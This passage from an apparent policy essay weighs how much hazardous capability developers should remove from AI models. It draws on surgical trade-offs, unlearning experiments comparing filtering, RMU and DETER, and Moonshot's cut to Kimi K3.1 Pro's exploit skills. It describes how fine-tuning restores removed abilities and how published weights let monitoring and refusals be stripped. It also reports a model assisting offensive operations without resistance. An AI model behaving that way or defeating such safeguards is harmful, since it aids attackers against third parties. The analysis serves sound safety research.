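Only the ratio of $H$ to $V$ affects the choice. The hypothetical numbers below show the total loss for three values of $H$, with $V$ set at 100.

| Removal level | Hazard remaining | Useful ability lost | Total loss, $H$ = 10 | Total loss, $H$ = 100 | Total loss, $H$ = 1,000 |
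|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 7 | 52 | 502 |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 8.5 | 31 | 256 |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 16.5 | 30 | 165 |
| 4 | 10% | 30% | 31 | 40 | 130 |
| 5 | 8% | 70% | 70.8 | 78 | 150 |

If $H$ is 100, the best choice is level 3. Going from level 2 to level 3 reduces harm by 10 and adds a loss of 9, while going on to level 4 would reduce harm by only 5 more and add a loss of 15. The best choice is level 1 if the true harm is ten times smaller and level 4 if it is ten times larger.

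A developer who considers the three values equally likely should use their average, 370, because the total loss rises in proportion to $H$. At that value, the total loss is 67 at level 4 and 70.5 at level 3, so the developer should remove slightly more than the middle estimate suggests. This difference arises because the highest estimate accounts for nine-tenths of the average.

Stopping at the first step that isn't worthwhile works only if each step achieves less than the one before. When Proud and Fram used RMU to remove a model's Perl ability, the score fell slowly for hundreds of steps and then collapsed within six. A developer who judged each step separately might have stopped just before the collapse, so it is safer to compare the total effects at every level of removal.

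The rule also can't show that releasing the model is a good idea. If $H$ is 1,000, even the best level leaves a total loss of 130. If the model as a whole is worth less than that, the developer should not release it.

### The onco-functional balance

Glioma surgeons weigh the benefit of removing more tumour against the function the patient may lose, a trade-off they call the onco-functional balance. Two patients with the same tumour can reasonably choose differently.

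Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a narrower operation gives 18 months of life with a 5% risk of lasting speech loss, and a wider one gives 20 months with a 20% risk. If a month without fluent speech is worth a fraction $q$ of an ordinary month, the narrower operation is worth $17.1 + 0.9q$ ordinary months and the wider one $16 + 4q$. The wider operation is better if $q$ is above about 0.35. $q$ might be below that for a patient who lives for conversation and well above it for one who wants to see a grandchild born.

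In practice, surgeons can't give each patient such exact risks. Brennum and colleagues found no factor recorded before or during surgery that was significantly associated with moderate or severe lasting deficits in their 92 patients. They could easily have missed one in such a small group, but a surgeon relying on these results could quote only the average risk.

Many surgeons set a limit rather than weigh the trade-off explicitly. They remove as much tumour as they can without cutting tissue that mapping has marked as essential. Most of the surgeons in Vooijs and colleagues' survey would not accept even a minor cognitive deficit in exchange for removing the whole tumour. Chen and colleagues' method does the reverse, fixing how much the model must forget and then minimising the damage. When a hazard threatens strangers, a limit on how much of it remains may be easier to defend than a limit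 on what users lose, but a strict limit on either can make the other much worse.

In breast cancer, the choice is whether to operate again when the first operation leaves a narrow margin. At the Cambridge unit, operating again on all 26 women with narrow margins would have prevented at most one local recurrence. In the Greater Manchester data, it would take at least 43 repeat operations to prevent one distant recurrence. A patient could reasonably think 43 operations to prevent a distant recurrence more worthwhile than 26 to prevent a local one, because distant recurrences are usually incurable. Both figures are very uncertain, the first because it depends on a single patient and the second because the margin may not cause the difference in distant recurrence.

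### Comparing rules without agreeing on the harm

Decision curve analysis compares rules across a range of values for harm instead of fixing one. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006 to judge whether prediction models would help doctors make better decisions. A doctor using it starts from a threshold probability $p$, the chance of disease at which treating and not treating seem equally good. Someone who would have another operation if the chance of remaining cancer were above 10% is treating one missed cancer as nine times as bad as one needless operation. The net benefit of a rule among $n$ patients is

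$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where true positives are patients who needed the treatment they received and false positives are those who didn't. Plotting this for every plausible $p$ shows which rule is best over which range.

The same calculation works for a data filter. *DETER*, the study that suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, reports its document classifier's accuracy at several cut-offs. The narrowest caught 51% of medical documents, and 94% of what it flagged was medical. The widest caught 99%, but only 45% of what it flagged was medical. A middle cut-off caught 85%, and about 72% of what it flagged was medical, a figure derived from the classifier's reported accuracy. The table shows the net benefit of these cut-offs for every 100 medical documents in the data.

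| Cut-off | Medical documents dropped | Harmless documents dropped | Net benefit, one medical document = 0.5 harmless | Net benefit, one medical document = 3 harmless | Net benefit, one medical document = 10 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 51 | 3 | 44 | 50 | 51 |
| Middle | 85 | 33 | 19 | 74 | 82 |
| Wide | 99 | 121 | −143 | 59 | 87 |

The best filter depends on how many harmless documents someone is willing to lose to catch one more medical document. The wide filter is best if that number is above about six, the narrow filter is best if it is below 0.9, and the middle filter is best in between. Two people who put the number at 10 and 1,000 can therefore agree on the wide filter without settling their disagreement about harm.

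*DETER* used two of these cut-offs. It used the wide one to decide which documents to leave out of the training data, because a missed medical document would teach the model medicine throughout pretraining. It used the narrow one to choose text for the gradient-ascent steps. A harmless document selected by mistake does more damage there, because those steps push the model away from what the document contains.

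The calculation treats all documents as equally important, though one detailed protocol may teach a model more than a hundred news stories do. A developer comparing finished models would need to replace the document counts with measurements of each model's abilities.

### Four ways to remove medicine

*DETER* compares four models with about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The first was trained on web text with the most heavily medical documents removed, which held 20% of the tokens. The second was trained on every document, but with the 20% of tokens that looked most medical hidden. The other two started with the filtered documents. One then underwent RMU, and the other, listed as DETER, was trained with gradient-ascent steps on medical text during pretraining.

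The losses in the table are relative to an unfiltered model, which was trained on everything. The general column measures how well the model predicts ordinary web text. The biology and medical columns measure the probability it assigns to correct answers in those subjects. The last column is the amount of medical text needed to make the model predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does.

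| Method | General loss (lower is better) | Biology loss (lower is better) | Medical loss (higher is better) | Relearning tokens (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

These losses are logarithms, so small differences can matter. A medical loss of 4.09 means the model gives each token of a correct answer, on a geometric average, about a 60th of its original probability. A biology loss of 0.59 leaves a little over half the original probability.

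DETER dominates token filtering on these four measures. Filtering stays on the frontier because it does the least damage, and RMU stays there because it has the highest medical loss. DETER no longer dominates token filtering if general-knowledge questions are added as a fifth measure, since token filtering had a loss of 0.12 on them and DETER 0.16. That difference is probably too small to matter, because the same measure for a smaller DETER model was 0.17 when averaged over four late stages of training and 0.28 at the last stage alone.

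For a hosted model that users can't fine-tune, the relearning column matters little unless someone steals the weights. RMU suppresses the most medicine but loses almost twice as much biology as DETER, so a developer about to train a new model would probably prefer DETER, which adds only about 2% to the computing. DETER and both kinds of filtering require training again, so a developer who wants to keep a finished model is left with RMU. If monitoring already stops most misuse, plain filtering may be enough, since it harms biology least. The medical column comes from direct questions, so a host should also test how much each model reveals when people ask in other ways.

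For a model that anyone can download, DETER is clearly the best of the four but would still give little protection. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of its pretraining data, and fine-tuning on that many costs a few cents. For an attacker with one dollar, $r(a)$ is close to 1 for all four models on this measure, so none of the methods would justify its damage to biology. If the subject were dangerous, these results would be a reason not to publish the weights.

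The relearning figure may slightly understate the protection. When a DETER model with 521 million parameters had caught up at predicting medical papers, its loss on medical questions was still 2.32, compared with 1.54 for the filtered model at the same point. But fine-tuning had also made the DETER model worse at general questions, so wider damage probably explains some of this gap. DETER's advantage also grew with model size. Relearning took 3 times as many tokens as with filtering in the smallest model, and 20 times as many in the largest. Because these tests used small models and medical knowledge, they don't establish whether the trend would continue for a hazardous subject in a frontier model.

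Combining the columns into a single score would hide these differences, and general loss can be especially misleading. In one experiment with 113-million-parameter models, the researchers changed only whether ordinary training and suppression shared the optimiser's running record of past gradients. General loss was almost the same with separate records (−0.02) and shared ones (−0.01), but loss on biology papers was 0.57 with separate records and 25.60 with shared ones. Sharing the record also seemed to remove far more medicine, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

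Each method also has its own settings. The researchers varied the strength of suppression and found that increasing it at first made relearning much harder with little general damage. Beyond a certain point, further increases did more general damage and added almost no protection. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting suppression after 60% of pretraining instead of at the beginning raised relearning from 13.5 to 16 times that of filtering. But it also raised biology loss from 0.70 to 1.02, so neither starting point was better on both measures.

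### What Moonshot's cut achieved

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had to choose an operating point for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with real hacking ability. The company introduced the open-weight model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that this extra training steadily improved the model's ability to exploit software flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

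It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%.

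The cut doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training would have raised the score by 57 points without the cut, and the cut removed only a sixth of that gain. An attacker also rarely needs one particular flaw. If success on each target were independent, an attacker with two targets would break into at least one of them 96% of the time with the released model and 99% of the time with the model without the cut.

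The strongest argument for the cut is that a release adds hazard only to the extent that it exceeds what attackers can already download. On Moonshot's test, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%. The uncut Kimi would have scored above that, and the released version scores below it. If the DeepSeek model is as easy to obtain and use as Kimi, the cut may have prevented most of the extra hazard in this one skill, even though the score barely changed.

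Moonshot's own standard is looser. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that the company wants to avoid releasing open weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot points out that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But people can use those closed models only through their developers' interfaces. According to TechInformed, British and American government institutes switched off the system-level safeguards of leading American models when comparing them with Kimi K3. The public versions have those safeguards on. A closed model's full ability is therefore a poor measure of what attackers can already use. A standard based on the frontier also allows more dangerous models each time a competitor releases a stronger one, even if defences have not improved.

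The score is also hard to convert into an estimate of harm. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in the government tests it achieved the same kind of control in none of 41 tasks involving the engine that runs web code in Chrome. The most capable models in the comparison did so in an average of 20. A harder test might show a larger or smaller difference between the two versions of K3.1 Pro than Moonshot's did.

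Judging whether this was a good amount to remove would take two more measurements. The first is how much the removal reduced other abilities. The released model scored 65.7% on a demanding coding test, close to the best closed model in Moonshot's comparison, but measuring how much coding ability was lost would require the uncut version's score on the same test. The second is how much training it would take to restore the removed ability, because anyone with the weights can train the model on security tasks. Removing the material so late in development could not erase what Kimi K3 had already learned, so regaining the lost 9.5 points might take little training.

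### When other safeguards allow a narrower cut

A surgeon can often cut less when radiotherapy follows, and a developer can sometimes do the same with monitoring, refusals and checks on who is using the model. If these let through a share $s$ of the misuse that would otherwise succeed, the quantity to minimise becomes

$$L(a) = H\,s\,r(a) + V\,c(a).$$

In the illustrative table, safeguards that stop 90% of misuse reduce an $H$ of 100 to an effective 10. The best choice then moves from level 3 to level 1, and the loss of useful ability falls from 15% to 2%.

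For a published model, $s$ is close to 1, because anyone running it can switch off the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. The government institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations even before anyone tampered with it, and The Decoder describes the model as assisting without resistance. A developer who publishes weights should therefore choose a removal level as if there were no other safeguard.

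Even for a hosted model, a developer can easily estimate $s$ too low. Suppose monitoring stops 99% of misuse, but there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights and uses them without monitoring. On average, about 6% of misuse then gets through, not 1%. The people able to steal a model may also be the most able to do harm with it, which would make the true figure higher.

The safeguards also need different weaknesses. If the same disguised question gets past both the refusals and the monitoring, having both is little better than having one. Capability removal helps partly because it doesn't depend on recognising a bad request, though fine-tuning or a supplied document can still defeat it.

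### Removing in stages

Repeatedly cutting capabilities from a model and retraining it between cuts is risky, because retraining can restore the dangerous capability. It makes more sense to stage the release. The developer can first host the model with a narrow cut and strong monitoring, study how people misuse it, and later decide whether to publish a version with more removed. Until then, the developer can widen the cut or withdraw the model at any time.

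If the three values of $H$ in the illustrative table are equally likely and the developer has to decide immediately, the lowest expected loss is 67. If testing could reveal the true value first, the developer would choose level 1, 3 or 4 accordingly, and the average loss would be about 56. Waiting for the information is therefore worth up to 11 units, minus any losses from the delay and the testing. Real tests would only narrow the range of $H$, so they would be worth less.

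Moonshot put K3.1 Pro in its own apps on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. The 12 days between give outsiders some time to test what they can get from the model by prompting it, but they can't measure how much training would restore a removed capability unless they can fine-tune the model. A developer could make that measurement possible by giving selected testers fine-tuning access before publishing the weights, and agreeing in advance what result would stop the release.

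Staging is less useful if the first version is already dangerous in the hands of its users, or if rivals will soon publish something equally capable. In the second case, waiting still protects people from the developer's own mistakes.

### Who should set the threshold

Most of the harm from misuse falls on people outside the developer, while the developer earns money from a more useful model. If a developer counted only a tenth of the harm in the illustrative example, it would treat an $H$ of 100 as 10 and, correctly applying the decision rule, choose level 1. The total loss to everyone would then be 52 instead of the 30 possible at level 3.

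That is a good reason for someone outside the company to set the limit on residual hazard, stated as a maximum score after an attack of a given cost. The developer, who knows the model best, could then choose the least damaging way to meet it. Governments have begun to set such limits. Baptista reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. The proposal treats the two abilities differently, although a model that can find a flaw may need little more to exploit it.

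A regulator could be more flexible by following NICE's rule for breast surgery, which treats a positive margin more strictly than a close one. It could forbid developers from publishing a model whose residual hazard is above a set level, and require them to justify how much they removed if the hazard falls in a band below that level. Within the band, virologists, security teams and other affected users would have a say in how much the abilities they lose are worth.

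An outside authority would have biases of its own. Officials are likely to be blamed for an attack that a published model made possible, but hardly anyone will blame them for a vaccine that took a year longer to develop, so they might demand wide cuts even where these add little safety. If developers had to publish the residual hazard and collateral loss at several removal levels, it would be easier to notice when a company or regulator had chosen one level even though another was better on one measure and no worse on the other.
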